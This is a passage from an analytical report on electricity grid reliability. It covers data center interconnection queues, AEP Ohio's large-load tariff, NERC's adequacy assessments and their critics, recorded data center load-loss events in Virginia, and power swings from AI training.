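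PJM has no comparable list, because each utility handles its own requests. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC, the federal regulator, found that PJM's rules appear unreasonable, partly because they lack an application and study process for large loads. PJM and the other grid operators had until mid-November to respond.

Utilities usually publish the load they have under contract, which is a stricter count. American Electric Power (AEP), the parent company of AEP Ohio, had 84 GW under contract in October 2026, 22% more than in its previous count. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) attributes most of the increase to one 10.4 GW data center in Ohio. In Texas, the utility CenterPoint expected 14 GW of its customers' projects to qualify for Batch Zero, according to *CenterPoint says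 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* (Walton, 2026). In Great Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem put contracted demand waiting to connect at 125 GW in June 2025, up from 41 GW seven months earlier.

| Area or utility | Date | Size | What counts as an entry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | August 2026 | 474 GW | Any tracked request, with or without studies | Utility Dive |
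| AEP, all its states | October 2026 | 84 GW | Large loads under contract | Howland |
| PPL Electric, Pennsylvania | August 2026 | 20.7 GW | Potential data centers with service agreements | Utility Dive |
| CenterPoint, Texas | July 2026 | 14 GW | Projects likely to qualify for Batch Zero | Walton |
| Great Britain | June 2025 | 125 GW | Demand with a connection contract | Ofgem |

Even signed contracts seem to overstate future demand. Berkeley Lab's chip count implies that all US data centers will need about 148 GW of connection capacity in 2030, and AEP alone has signed contracts for more than half that amount. Some of AEP's customers are not data centers, and many will connect after 2030, but it still seems unlikely that one company's territory will account for so large a share of the national total.

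### Why requests exceed demand

Many requests in Texas appear to be what Energy Central calls "phantom" loads, from large cloud companies comparing several sites for one project. Applying at several sites makes sense for each company because a year's delay costs far more than an application, and the company can build where it gets power first. AEP Ohio's highest study fee, $100,000, comes to $1 per kilowatt for a 100 MW site. Companies also request more power than they will draw.

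These effects multiply. Suppose customers request 100 GW, half of which is not duplicated. They build 60% of that, and the finished sites draw 70% of what they asked for:

100 GW × 50% × 60% × 70% = 21 GW

The percentages are only illustrative, and the evidence for replacing them is better for some than for others. No good measurement of duplicate requests exists. The Texas audit may provide one, since it requires developers to disclose their owners and finances, and ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers for it (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

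The last number is easier to replace. ERCOT and Berkeley Lab both put it at about half, and using that figure lowers the result from 21 GW to 15 GW.

Texas data give a rough indication of how much requested load gets built. In February conference slides published by NERC (2026), ERCOT listed 5,728 MW of large loads that had gone through its connection process and were operating. Another 3,058 MW had permission to switch on but were not operating, and 14,123 MW had approved studies but no permission yet. The operating load equals 1.2% of the 474 GW queue, but that figure is far too low to use as a completion rate because more than half of the requests in the queue were less than a year old.

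It is fairer to compare operating load with the older queue. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an independent tally of ERCOT's slides, implies that this queue held about 38 GW in 2022. If every megawatt operating in February 2026 came from that queue, 15% of it had become demand after more than three years. Including sites with permission to switch on raises the share to 23%. ERCOT counts an operating site at the highest load it has drawn, so the 15% accounts for sites that use less than they requested. More of the 2022 projects may still open, but some of the operating sites must have applied later. The 2022 queue also predates most of the AI boom, so the rate may be different for today's applicants.

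Utilities also discount the requests they receive. In documentation for PJM, AEP says it started with roughly 35 GW of requests at AEP Ohio, kept only customers that controlled their land and were ready to sign, and counted 60% of what remained. The 60% matched the minimum payment in its tariffs at the time, so it reflects what customers had to pay for rather than how much power data centers have been observed to use.

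### What happened when AEP Ohio raised the price of a request

By March 2023, AEP Ohio had run out of transmission capacity to bring more power into central Ohio, and it stopped signing up new data centers there. It had inquiries for about 30 GW, according to Utility Dive. Peak demand from all its customers together was 8 to 10.5 GW in recent years, and the data centers operating in central Ohio in 2024 used about 600 MW, the Columbus Dispatch (2024) reported. Building lines for 30 GW would have wasted a huge amount of money if most of the projects were never built.

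In May 2024, AEP Ohio asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio to make data centers pay for ten years for at least 90% of the capacity they requested. Microsoft, Google and Amazon backed a rival settlement. In July 2025, the commission instead adopted a settlement between AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others, and ordered the utility to lift its moratorium (PUCO, 2025).

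The resulting tariff applies to new data centers of 25 MW or more. The contract covers the ramp-up period plus eight years, usually twelve years in total. Once the ramp-up ends, the customer pays each month for at least 85% of the demand it contracted for. A customer that contracted for 300 MW but drew only 100 MW would pay for 255 MW. The customer can leave early only after five years at the full contracted capacity, and then owes another three years of minimum charges. Unless a customer has both a strong credit rating and plenty of cash, it must also post collateral equal to half of the minimum charges for the whole term.

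By the September 2025 deadline, customers had paid for studies of 13,022.7 MW, a figure AEP Ohio confirmed in its November letter. When the utility presented the contracts, customers signed for only 5,642 MW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Each step reduced the load to about 43% of its previous level, leaving 19% of the original 30 GW.

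| Step | Load | Share of original inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries before the tariff | About 30,000 MW | 100% |
| Paid for a study, September 2025 | 13,022.7 MW | 43% |
| Signed contracts, February 2026 | 5,642 MW | 19% |

AEP Ohio had calculated that the line from Indiana would make room for the first 5,454.5 MW of new projects in its central Ohio queue. Customers there signed for only 4,842 MW, so the utility might now be able to move later applicants forward and postpone or avoid building the second regional upgrade. However, other utilities' data centers will use some of the same capacity.

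AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects. Many of the projects that dropped out probably were speculative, particularly those in the 17 GW that left at the first step. A developer with a real project would rarely abandon it over a $100,000 fee and a requirement to prove that it controlled a site. But those customers could read the tariff's contract terms before paying the fee, so some may have left because of those terms.

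The second drop, from 13 GW to 5.6 GW, is harder to interpret. Customers received their contracts just after learning that service would start in late 2031 at the earliest. A company with money, land and chips on order could reasonably decide not to wait six years. No similar group of customers faced the same delay without the minimum payments, so the effects of the payments and the delay cannot be separated. The collateral rule is also harder for small developers to meet than for the largest technology companies, and a developer short of cash may still have a serious project.

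Projects that left Ohio may have gone elsewhere. The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that the tariff risks driving data centers to other states. If that happened, requests fell in Ohio while national demand stayed the same. AEP's contracts in Texas grew from 13 GW to about 36 GW between the fall of 2025 and February 2026, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026). Ohio customers were making their decisions in the same months, but the totals don't show whether the two are linked, and demand in Texas was growing rapidly anyway.

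The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes the 30 GW starting figure. Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reported that the association's president, Ryan Augsburger, argued that AEP Ohio gave the figure to the media but never used it as a planning forecast, and that the utility's forecast to PJM has not fallen. AEP's documents support him on the planning forecast. In one account, it heavily discounted unsigned requests, and in September 2025 slides for PJM, AEP (2025) said all its projects through 2030 were backed by some form of contract. The tariff may therefore have shortened the queue without much changing the forecast that affects customers' bills.

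Older contracts, which are so far exempt, further limit the tariff's effect. AEP Ohio had signed 12,219 MW of data center agreements before the tariff took effect, more than twice the 5,642 MW signed under it by February 2026. These figures do not yet measure how much load gets built, because customers under the new tariff will not draw power until the lines are ready.

### How delays distort forecasts

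Contracts and discounts deal with projects that will never open, but do much less about projects that open late. NERC told reporters in May 2026 that growth in large loads was complicating forecasts because "the rate of completion is not super stable," according to Utility Dive's *Data center interconnection delays complicate demand forecasting*. Bloomberg Government's *Slow Data Center Hookups Offer US Power Grids Summer Relief* (2026) reported that demand across the areas NERC assesses was still on course to rise by 11 GW from the previous summer, but that several grid operators had lowered their forecasts because data centers were connecting more slowly than expected.

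The revision in Texas was especially large. An earlier ERCOT report, which state lawmakers required to include utilities' estimates of large loads, had forecast a summer peak of 112 GW. In April ERCOT put the likely range at 90.5 to 98 GW. Better modeling of how existing loads behave at the peak, and more data centers and cryptocurrency mines willing to reduce their power use, also lowered NERC's forecast for the state.

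When fewer data centers open than a utility forecast, its next forecast should depend on whether the missing projects were canceled or delayed. Suppose a utility expects 4 GW of new data centers every year, and only 2 GW opens in 2026. If developers canceled the rest, and the same share cancels again, the utility should plan for 2 GW in 2027. If the missing projects are a year late and everything else opens on time, it should plan for 6 GW. The utility can't tell which happened from metered demand, because the new data centers add 2 GW in 2026 in both cases. NERC counts only projects that have moved beyond the speculative stage, according to POWER Magazine, but a utility can't use that rule to determine when a committed project will open.

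The cause of the delay also matters. The customers in Ohio aren't using electricity yet because they are waiting for a transmission line. If a planner mistook this for weak demand and postponed the line, they would wait even longer.

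## Simulations of future power shortages

Engineers use adequacy studies to work out whether a region's power plants could supply a given set of data centers on a very hot or very cold day. Planners use the same kind of simulation to set reserve margins. Most warnings of shortages around 2030 come from these studies.

### How an adequacy study works

The modeler begins with a demand forecast and a list of the power plants that should be running in the study year, with the size of each and how often it is likely to break down. A simulation program uses the weather of a past year to set demand and the output of wind and solar farms for every hour. It draws breakdowns at random, charges and discharges the batteries, imports what neighboring regions can spare, and reduces the load of customers who have agreed to cuts. If demand still exceeds supply in any hour, that day counts as a shortage.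 The program repeats the year thousands of times with different weather and breakdowns.

If 10,000 simulated years contain 1,000 days with a shortage, the loss-of-load expectation is 0.1 day a year, and the region exactly meets the usual target. The same simulations also give the number of hours the shortages last and the amount of energy customers go without. NERC expresses this missing energy in parts per million (ppm) of yearly demand.

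A grid of ten plants is small enough to work out by hand. Each plant produces 100 MW and has a 10% chance of being broken down at the hour of peak demand, whatever happens to the others. If the peak is 800 MW, the region can lose two plants and still serve everyone. The chance of losing three or more is one minus the chances of losing none, one or two:

1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194) = 7.0%

Now a 100 MW data center connects and the peak rises to 900 MW. The region can afford to lose only one plant:

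1 − (0.349 + 0.387) = 26.4%

Increasing demand by an eighth nearly quadruples the risk of a shortage, from 7.0% to 26.4%. If the data center switches off whenever supply is short, the other customers run short only when three or more plants fail, so their risk returns to 7.0%. The data center then goes without grid power at 26.4% of such peaks.

Building an eleventh 100 MW plant for the data center lowers the risk of a shortage to 9.0%, which is still above the original 7.0% because the new plant can break down too. Planners therefore credit a plant with less than its full capacity. With the original 800 MW peak, raising each plant's chance of failure from 10% to 12% raises the risk from 7.0% to 10.9%.

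These figures are for a single peak hour. If the year had ten days with such a peak and demand were low on the rest, the loss-of-load expectation would be 10 × 7.0% = 0.7 days a year, seven times the usual target.

Real plants also tend to fail together, because a hard freeze stops gas wells and power plants across several states at once. Suppose that on one peak day in ten, extreme cold gives each plant in the toy grid a 40% chance of failing, while on the other days the chance is 6.7%. The average chance of failure is still 10%, but the risk of a shortage at the 800 MW peak rises from 7.0% to 10.6%. Models that treat breakdowns as independent will therefore underestimate the risk of winter shortages.

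### The long-term warnings

As of early December, NERC's latest long-term assessment was the one published in January 2026. It rates an area as high risk if the simulation shows more than 2.4 hours of shortage a year or unserved energy above 20 ppm, or if the area misses its own target. An area at elevated risk has enough supply for normal conditions but could run short in extreme weather. NERC put 13 of its 23 areas in one of these two categories for at least one year between 2026 and 2030. Five of them reach high risk: PJM, ERCOT, the Great Basin, the Pacific Northwest and MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and part of the South.

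| Area | Hours of shortage, 2027 | Hours of shortage, 2029 | Unserved energy, 2029 | High risk from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 0.61 | 9.97 | 65.5 ppm | 2029 |
| MISO | 0.23 | 6.61 | 42.4 ppm | 2028 |
| ERCOT | 0.95 | 3.64 | 18.8 ppm | 2029 |

In the simulations for PJM in 2029, unserved energy averages 67,581 megawatt-hours a year. Spread over about ten hours, that is an average shortfall of 6.8 GW. If operators rotated the outages evenly, each customer would lose roughly half an hour's worth of average electricity use a year. But most simulated years have little or no shortage, and a few have a severe one.

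A reserve margin can be a poor guide to the risk of shortages, as in Texas. NERC expects ERCOT to have a summer margin of 30.8% in 2029, more than twice its target, but still rates it as high risk. NERC measures the margin at the summer peak, while most of the simulated risk falls in winter, when cold can push demand far above the forecast. In summer, the risk is highest around 9 p.m., after solar output has ended.

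The results for the western areas are not comparable with those for other areas. NERC explains that the western model produces higher values because its results are not probability-weighted averages. The model gave 310 hours of shortage for the Great Basin in 2029, but parts of the assessment rate the area's risk that year as only elevated.

In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a much more alarming study, *Evaluating the Reliability and Security of the United States Electric Grid*. The department calculated that annual outage hours could rise from single digits to more than 800 by 2030 if 104 GW of power plants retired as planned. Even with no retirements, the risk rose 34-fold. The department assumed that developers would complete only the most advanced projects, which left few additions after 2026. The 800-hour figure mostly reflects that assumption, because any model in which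 demand grows for four years while construction nearly stops will show a severe shortage.

Other studies of PJM also projected shortages by 2030, but their estimates differ widely. DiGangi (2026), in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*, reports on a study funded by Pennsylvania's utility commission. In that study's worst case, PJM would have shortages on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times the planning target. *The Next Decade in PJM*, a study by the consultancy Synapse for the trade group Advanced Energy United, found that PJM would miss its target in 2030 under current policies. Energy Central gives that result as 1.6 days a year, or 16 times the target. NERC's estimate of ten hours of shortages in 2029 would equal two or three days if a typical shortage lasted four hours.

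The Synapse result is more persuasive because the trade group that paid for the study favors renewables, batteries and demand reduction, and had no interest in exaggerating the need for gas or coal plants. PJM's July 2026 auction also suggests a risk of shortages, since it secured less capacity than the region requires. In the Synapse study, building renewables and storage faster and reducing demand further cut the shortages by 97%.

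These findings quickly reversed an earlier one. In November 2024, PJM (2024) concluded that Pennsylvania would have adequate resources in 2032 even if nobody built a new plant there. That analysis covered one state, not the whole region, but PJM's projected growth in yearly energy use also rose from 2.3% to 4.8% a year between two successive NERC assessments.

New York's grid operator, NYISO, expects a statewide shortfall of about 225 MW in 2033 that grows to more than 1,850 MW by 2036, Walton (2026) reported in *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*. It is the first statewide deficit NYISO has projected. Business Standard's *New York faces looming power shortage as data centre demand surges* (2026) explains that NYISO measures the deficit against demand plus required reserves, so a 225 MW deficit would reduce reserves before it caused any blackouts.

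In 2024, NYISO projected that New York City would be 97 MW short for three hours on the peak day of 2034. According to NYSRC (2026), the council that sets the state's reliability rules, NYISO lowered its demand forecast for the city by 200 MW in May 2025, about twice the projected deficit, before it had asked anyone to propose a solution. A forecast revision could also eliminate the 225 MW deficit in 2033, but it would have to be much larger to eliminate the 1,850 MW deficit in 2036.

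### The calmer seasonal outlooks

NERC's seasonal assessments are much less worrying. The summer 2026 assessment put no region at high risk and found that resources available at the summer peak had grown by 58 GW in a year. According to Utility Dive, solar supplied 16 GW of that, storage 15 GW and gas 7 GW, and much of the rest came from plants returning from maintenance. Four areas faced elevated risk in extreme heat, down from six the summer before. Anticipated resources rose by 7% in MISO and 12% in ERCOT, and both areas went from elevated to normal risk.

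Part of the improvement in Texas came from a 4.5% drop in NERC's demand forecast. Federal orders that kept old plants open do not explain the better outlook, because NERC left those plants out of its summer figures (Canary Media, 2026).

The winter outlook also improved. In November 2026, NERC found that resources were in better shape, although it expected demand to rise in 21 of its 23 areas. A year earlier, POWER Magazine had reported that peak demand had risen by 20.2 GW since the previous winter while resources had grown by only 9.4 GW. NERC's president, Jim Robb, still told operators to expect a difficult season with El Niño weather. Skinner quoted him as saying, "We anticipate operators will need everything in their tool kit." The main concern is delivering gas and electricity. *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reported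 that parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could run short in extreme weather if gas pipelines or transmission lines reach their limits.

The longer outlook for the Midwest has also improved. Federal regulators approved MISO's fast track for urgently needed power plants too late for NERC to include it in its simulations. NERC reports that the fast-track projects could add more than 20 GW of summer capacity by 2030 and 8.6 GW of winter capacity by the winter of 2028–29, compared with a projected winter shortfall of 7 GW. If developers finish them on time, the shortfall in MISO's reserve margin disappears. Other projects with signed connection agreements in MISO totaled 54 GW in July 2025 and more than 70 GW by December, mostly solar and batteries. Utility Dive reported in 2026 that forecast additions were outpacing demand growth.

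MISO therefore went from a projected shortage to a probable surplus in about a year, largely because of projects that NERC had left out of its model. PJM also has a fast track, with about 11 GW of proposed plants that NERC left out too, but it is less certain how much they will help. PJM told NERC that it expected advanced projects to add 8.3 GW of summer capacity over seven years. The same projects would add only 3.4 GW in winter, when PJM's simulated shortages are worst.

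### What the modelers count

The best-known criticism of NERC's method is the consultancy Grid Strategies' *Review of NERC’s 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson, 2026). They argue that the risk of shortages may be less severe than NERC found, because NERC undercounts plants that are likely to connect, gives too little credit for power from other regions, and relies on forecasts that can overestimate large loads. They accept that slow connections for new plants and a lack of transmission between regions are serious dangers.

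The effect of plant retirements is harder to judge than the critics' list suggests, because NERC may have counted some plants that will stay open and missed others that will close. It assumed that about 92 GW of fossil and nuclear plants would retire by 2035. Owners often postpone closures when prices rise, and MISO's simulation for 2029 included 14 GW of retirements that NERC calls uncertain. NERC also excluded another 65 GW of fossil plants whose owners have announced plans to close them but have not started the formal process. If those plants close too, the simulations are too optimistic.

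An old plant that is kept open may still fail to run. DiGangi (2026), in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*, reported that the energy unavailable from US plants rose in 2025 by 39.8 TWh for coal and 19.1 TWh for gas. Averaged over the year, those increases equal the loss of another 4.5 GW of coal and 2.2 GW of gas. NERC assumes in its long-term assessment that equipment will perform as well as it has in the past, and the toy grid shows how much a small rise in the failure rate can matter.

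Analysts disagree about how many new plants will open and how much each will contribute to reliability. *A preliminary review of seasonal capacity supply* (Brooks, 2026), published by the environmental law group Earthjustice, found that NERC's generation forecasts appeared lower than those from other sources. NERC's main reserve margin counts projects that are under construction or have signed connection agreements, and leaves out those at earlier stages. This rule is too strict for a study of 2030, because developers can plan and build a battery before then. It may be too generous for a forecast of next year, because local opposition, permits and equipment shortages also delay projects with signed agreements.

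How much a new solar farm improves reliability depends on when shortages occur. Modelers estimate its contribution by running the simulation with and without the farm and measuring how much other capacity it replaces. The first solar farms in a region contribute a lot because they produce power on hot afternoons. As more are built, the risk of shortages shifts to the evening, and each additional farm contributes much less. ERCOT has switched to this method, which considerably lowered its credit for solar. Batteries can supply power for a few hours after sunset, but they cannot meet a region's needs during a freeze that lasts for days unless the region has spare power to recharge them.

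Imports help because two regions rarely have their worst hour at the same time. Suppose the toy grid, with its 800 MW peak, builds strong lines to an identical neighbor. The combined system has 20 plants and a 1,600 MW peak, and runs short only when five or more plants fail, which lowers the chance of a shortage from 7.0% to 4.3%. Brooks and colleagues want NERC to count power that neighbors could probably send as well as power they have promised under firm contracts. The objection is that a large storm can leave every region short at once, with no power to spare. NERC's summer outlook listed New England as an elevated risk partly because the region had fewer firm contracts than before and relied more on power it might not get.

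How much help a region can expect from its neighbors during a shortage depends on the weather in every region, so studying each region separately is not enough to determine it. In 2025, NERC tested a common simulation of whole interconnections, and it has asked the industry to develop the approach for NERC's next assessment.

Unbuilt data centers probably matter most in these simulations. NERC leaves out speculative projects, but after it collected its data, PJM and ERCOT both revised their forecasts because some expected projects had slowed or failed to appear. NERC acknowledges that lower forecasts would shrink the shortages it found. In Pennsylvania, electricity use stayed roughly flat in 2025, but the Pennsylvania PUC, the state's utility commission, reports that industrial use could grow by an average of 18.56% a year through 2030, mainly because of expected large loads. At that rate,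 it would more than double in five years. Concerned about such forecasts, state lawmakers ordered the commission to review the utilities' methods every year, and Pennsylvania PUC (2026) is its first report under the law.

In Texas, a 2025 law lets the grid operator, ERCOT, order large new electricity users to cut their demand in an emergency, so ERCOT counts those cuts as a resource. It included 13.3 GW of demand reduction for summer 2026, up from 2.7 GW in the previous assessment, and expects 53.1 GW by 2030. These cuts offset most of a new data center's demand in the reserve margin. The margin therefore depends on whether tens of gigawatts of data centers will switch off when told to, which nobody has tried at that scale.

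A more basic problem is that the simulations connect every forecast data center on schedule, even in a year when the region has too little power for it. In practice, a utility can make customers wait to connect, as AEP Ohio has done. A simulated shortage in 2030 may therefore lead to longer waits or higher prices rather than household blackouts.

### Whether the warnings lean toward caution

Reliability organizations have reasons to be cautious. The public and politicians blame planners when a region runs short of power, whereas building too much raises customers' bills somewhat for years, and few of them know why. RPA, a planning group for the New York area, calls NYISO's forecasts conservative and says they need to be, because NYISO's job is to keep the power on at all times.

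NERC's presentation also makes its results look worse. In *Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, Moura and Hegerle (2026) showed federal regulators a map that colors each area by its worst rating in five years. PJM therefore appears as high risk, although it does not reach that rating until 2029. The map prints the year, but readers notice the color first. According to a Utility Dive headline, NERC's president has also spoken of a "five-alarm fire" for grid reliability, which is much stronger wording than the assessment uses.

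Governments act on these studies. An Energy Department order on the Centralia power plant, which the State of Washington filed with its legal challenge, cited both NERC and a study by the consultancy E3. E3 had found that the Northwest would need nearly 9,000 MW of new capacity by 2030 and that developers were actively working on only 3,000 MW. An administration that wants to keep coal plants open can use such findings to justify doing so. The critics also have interests, since companies that build solar farms, batteries and transmission lines gain if regulators credit those resources more fully.

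NERC answers the charge of exaggeration in the assessment itself, where it describes its projections as a snapshot of industry plans in July 2025 and states that they "are not predictions of what will happen". On this view, a high-risk rating means that current plans are inadequate, and NERC expects regulators and utilities to change them. NERC also names the fast-track projects it left out and explains that MISO's would close the gap. It adds that state regulators and utilities in MISO have a legal duty to keep supply adequate and can adjust the timing of new loads, new plants and retirements.

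This is a fair defense of the assessment, but it doesn't justify quoting the ratings as a forecast of blackouts. NERC's record also counts against a simple bias toward alarm. It promptly lowered its risk ratings for MISO and ERCOT when supply grew, and the Senate Energy Committee's *Solar Energy and Storage Reduces Risk of Outages* notes that it did the same for the Southwest Power Pool. It also assumes that plants and lines will open on schedule, which is optimistic because at least 390 of nearly 900 transmission projects were already late. The omissions clearly made the outlook for MISO too pessimistic, but there is much less reason to suspect exaggeration in PJM, where a study funded by clean-energy companies also found a shortage.

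### Why a calm season does not refute a long-term warning

The summer outlook and NERC's high risk ratings for PJM and ERCOT can both be correct because they cover different periods. The outlook covers the next few months, using plants that already exist or are about to open. The ratings begin in 2029, after several more years of data center growth and plant closures. The outlook also leaves out winter, when the simulations put most of PJM's risk and, until late in the decade, most of ERCOT's.

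A single year without a shortage is weak evidence that a warning was wrong, even when the warning covered that season. A region that exactly meets the target of one day of shortage in ten years has about a 90% chance of avoiding a shortage in a given year. A region ten times worse, with an expected one day of shortage a year, still has a 37% chance if the days fall independently. Its real chance is higher because shortages cluster in bad storms. Five years without a shortage would be much stronger evidence. Assuming independence, the first region has about a 61% chance of such a run, and the second has less than a 1% chance.

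Warnings can also prevent the shortages they describe. MISO created its fast track because planners expected a deficit, and if the new plants open in time, there will be no deficit. This makes the warnings hard to test, because if no blackout occurs, the people who issued them can say the warnings worked.

Checking the assumptions is a better test than waiting for a blackout. By the summer of 2027, anyone will be able to compare the plants that opened or retired, and the data centers that connected, with the lists NERC used in July 2025. NERC's next assessment will allow an earlier check, because it will use data from July 2026 and include MISO's fast-track projects. If NERC still rates MISO as high risk with those projects included, their earlier omission will no longer explain the rating.

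## Recorded disturbances caused by data centers

Data centers have already disturbed the grid several times, so the evidence comes mostly from measurements, not forecasts. In the largest events, many data centers simultaneously stopped drawing grid power after a brief drop in voltage. Rapid power swings during AI training are a separate problem. Engineers have measured these swings thoroughly inside data centers but much less on the grid.

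### Northern Virginia, July 10, 2024

At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230,000-volt transmission line and caused a permanent short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, describes what followed.

Breakers disconnected the line after 42 milliseconds. Many faults on overhead lines clear themselves, for example when a branch falls away, so utilities often set breakers to close again automatically. The breakers at each end of this line were set to try three times. Because the arrester was still faulty, every attempt caused another short circuit and lowered the voltage nearby to between 25% and 40% of normal. The area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds.

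| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms | Both ends of the line reclose |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms | End A recloses a second time |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms | End B recloses a second time |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms | End A recloses a third time |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms | End B recloses a third time |

A typical battery system supplies the computers during a dip and returns them to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But some of these data centers also had a control that counted dips. After a set number, typically three within one minute, it moved the site to backup power until someone switched it back by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours.

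The customers' own equipment disconnected about 1,500 MW in total, all of it data center load. Some sites used a flywheel that keeps the power on while a diesel engine starts. That design switches to the engine at the first voltage dip, and staff usually have to return the site to the grid manually.

NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reclosing sequence and the counters. If the dips had been at least 31 seconds apart, no minute would have contained three of them, and a typical counter would not have tripped. However, longer gaps would keep a line with only a temporary fault out of service longer.

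### Why a sudden drop in load is dangerous

The loss of load pushed the frequency up to 60.047 hertz, and it took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 107% of normal. Operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks, devices that raise voltage. NERC found that neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level.

A larger loss of demand could lead to a power shortage. Governors cut the plants' output as the frequency rises, but plants already running at their minimum can't go any lower. If too many plants then disconnect to protect themselves, supply falls below demand.

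A sudden rise in voltage is a more local danger. Heavily loaded lines tend to pull voltage down, so operators use capacitors to support it. When a cluster of data centers disconnects, the load on the lines suddenly drops while the capacitors are still on, and voltage jumps. The jump can cause more equipment to disconnect.

Engineers have long planned for the sudden loss of large power plants, but NERC says they have not planned for losses of load on this scale. Operators would also face a sudden shortage of power if 1,500 MW of data centers reconnected at once, so NERC recommends that utilities agree in advance on how fast large customers may reconnect.

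A larger grid can safely lose more load at once. In 2025, ERCOT estimated that a sudden loss of more than about 2,600 MW could push the frequency in Texas above 60.4 hertz, close to the level at which power plants start to disconnect. That is about 6,500 MW per hertz of change. The equivalent figure for the much larger eastern grid during the 2024 Virginia event was roughly 32,000 MW per hertz. This suggests that the same loss would move the frequency about five times as far in Texas, but the comparison is rough because ERCOT's estimate assumes unfavorable conditions, while the Virginia figure comes from an ordinary summer evening.

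### Later and larger events

About 1,500 MW disconnected in the same utility's territory on February 17, 2025, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. The article also gives preliminary findings on PJM's largest event so far, on July 22, 2026. At 7:56 a.m., a mechanical failure caused a fault on a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia, and breakers correctly took the line out of service. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW then switched to backup power. This drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused data centers drawing another 1,099 MW to disconnect.

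Total demand in PJM fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. The two waves add up to slightly more, perhaps because some load had already returned. Texas RE and others gave a figure of about 3,000 MW, which is close to the size of the first wave alone. PJM ordered power plants to reduce their output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC's standards allow.

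The second wave is the most worrying part of the event because it shows one group of data centers causing another to disconnect. The event was about 45% larger than the loss ERCOT considers safe for Texas. Well over a third of the roughly 10 GW of large computational load that PJM serves disconnected within a short time.

Counters probably don't explain the first wave of disconnections, because they trigger only after several dips and POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* describes a single fault. If that is right, many data centers disconnected at the first dip, and changing the counters would not have prevented most of the loss. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the data centers were too sensitive and were disconnecting too early.

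In August, PJM reported no significant effects on reliability. But in November, when it asked FERC to approve new rules, it said such events had posed serious threats to the grid (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). Both statements can be true, since an event can threaten the grid without causing significant harm, but PJM had more reason to stress the danger in November.

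Texas has had similar events at cryptocurrency mines. In January, NERC (2026) published a review of mines that cut their load when voltage dipped during routine faults. NERC had also noted losses of oil and gas load, so the problem is not unique to computers. According to POWER Magazine's report on NERC's annual reliability review, data centers across the continent caused two load losses of more than 1 GW in 2025 and many of more than 0.1 GW. ERCOT's count of such events has risen since 2023.

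### Power swings during AI training

Training an AI model can disturb the grid even when nothing has gone wrong. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia (2025) published power readings from a large training job on Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip draws close to its maximum power while computing and close to idle power while exchanging results. Because the chips work in step, their swings in power add up.

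*EasyRider* (2026), a paper proposing a new power supply for server racks, puts the drop at 80% of an H100's power, almost instantly. An H100 draws up to about 0.7 kW, so for a job on 100,000 chips the swing could be:

100,000 × 0.7 kW × 80% = 56 MW

Campuses are growing well beyond that size. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that 2 GW sites are already partly running. If one job occupied a whole 2 GW campus and its chips drew half the power, an 80% drop in the chips' power use would cut demand by 800 MW. Power plants can't follow such swings. NVIDIA says plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase in demand.

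The frequency of the swings matters as well as their size. Most of the variation in the readings from Choukse and colleagues was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one swing every five seconds to three every second. Parts of the grid have natural frequencies in this range, so the oscillations could build up. Distant regions joined by long transmission lines can swing against each other below about 1 hertz, and generators in the same plant or in neighboring plants can swing against each other between about 1 and 2.5 hertz.

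Choukse and colleagues also warn that the swings could damage the shafts of large turbines. They put the natural frequencies of those shafts at about 7 hertz and above, higher than the frequencies of most of the variation they measured. But abrupt swings also contain weaker components at multiples of their main frequency, and those could match the shafts' natural frequencies. The risk to turbines therefore depends on how abrupt the swings are, and it is less direct than the risk of slow oscillations between regions.

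The best-documented example of such an oscillation came from a faulty gas-fired unit at a Florida power plant in January 2019. The oscillations grew quickly and stopped only when the unit went out of service. The unit's output swung by about 200 MW, and the event caused no serious disruption. Choukse and colleagues argue that a large training job could produce bigger swings. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) mentions "significant oscillations" from large loads, but gives no sizes and reports no damage. The evidence that training has harmed a grid is therefore much weaker than the evidence on sudden load losses.

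### Ways to smooth the swings

Choukse and colleagues tested or simulated three remedies. The first, software called Firefly, gives the chips filler calculations whenever their activity drops. It could hold power as high as the chips' rated maximum, and it slowed training by less than 5%. However, it wastes energy and needs processors to check the chips every millisecond. A fault in the filler calculations can also crash the training job.

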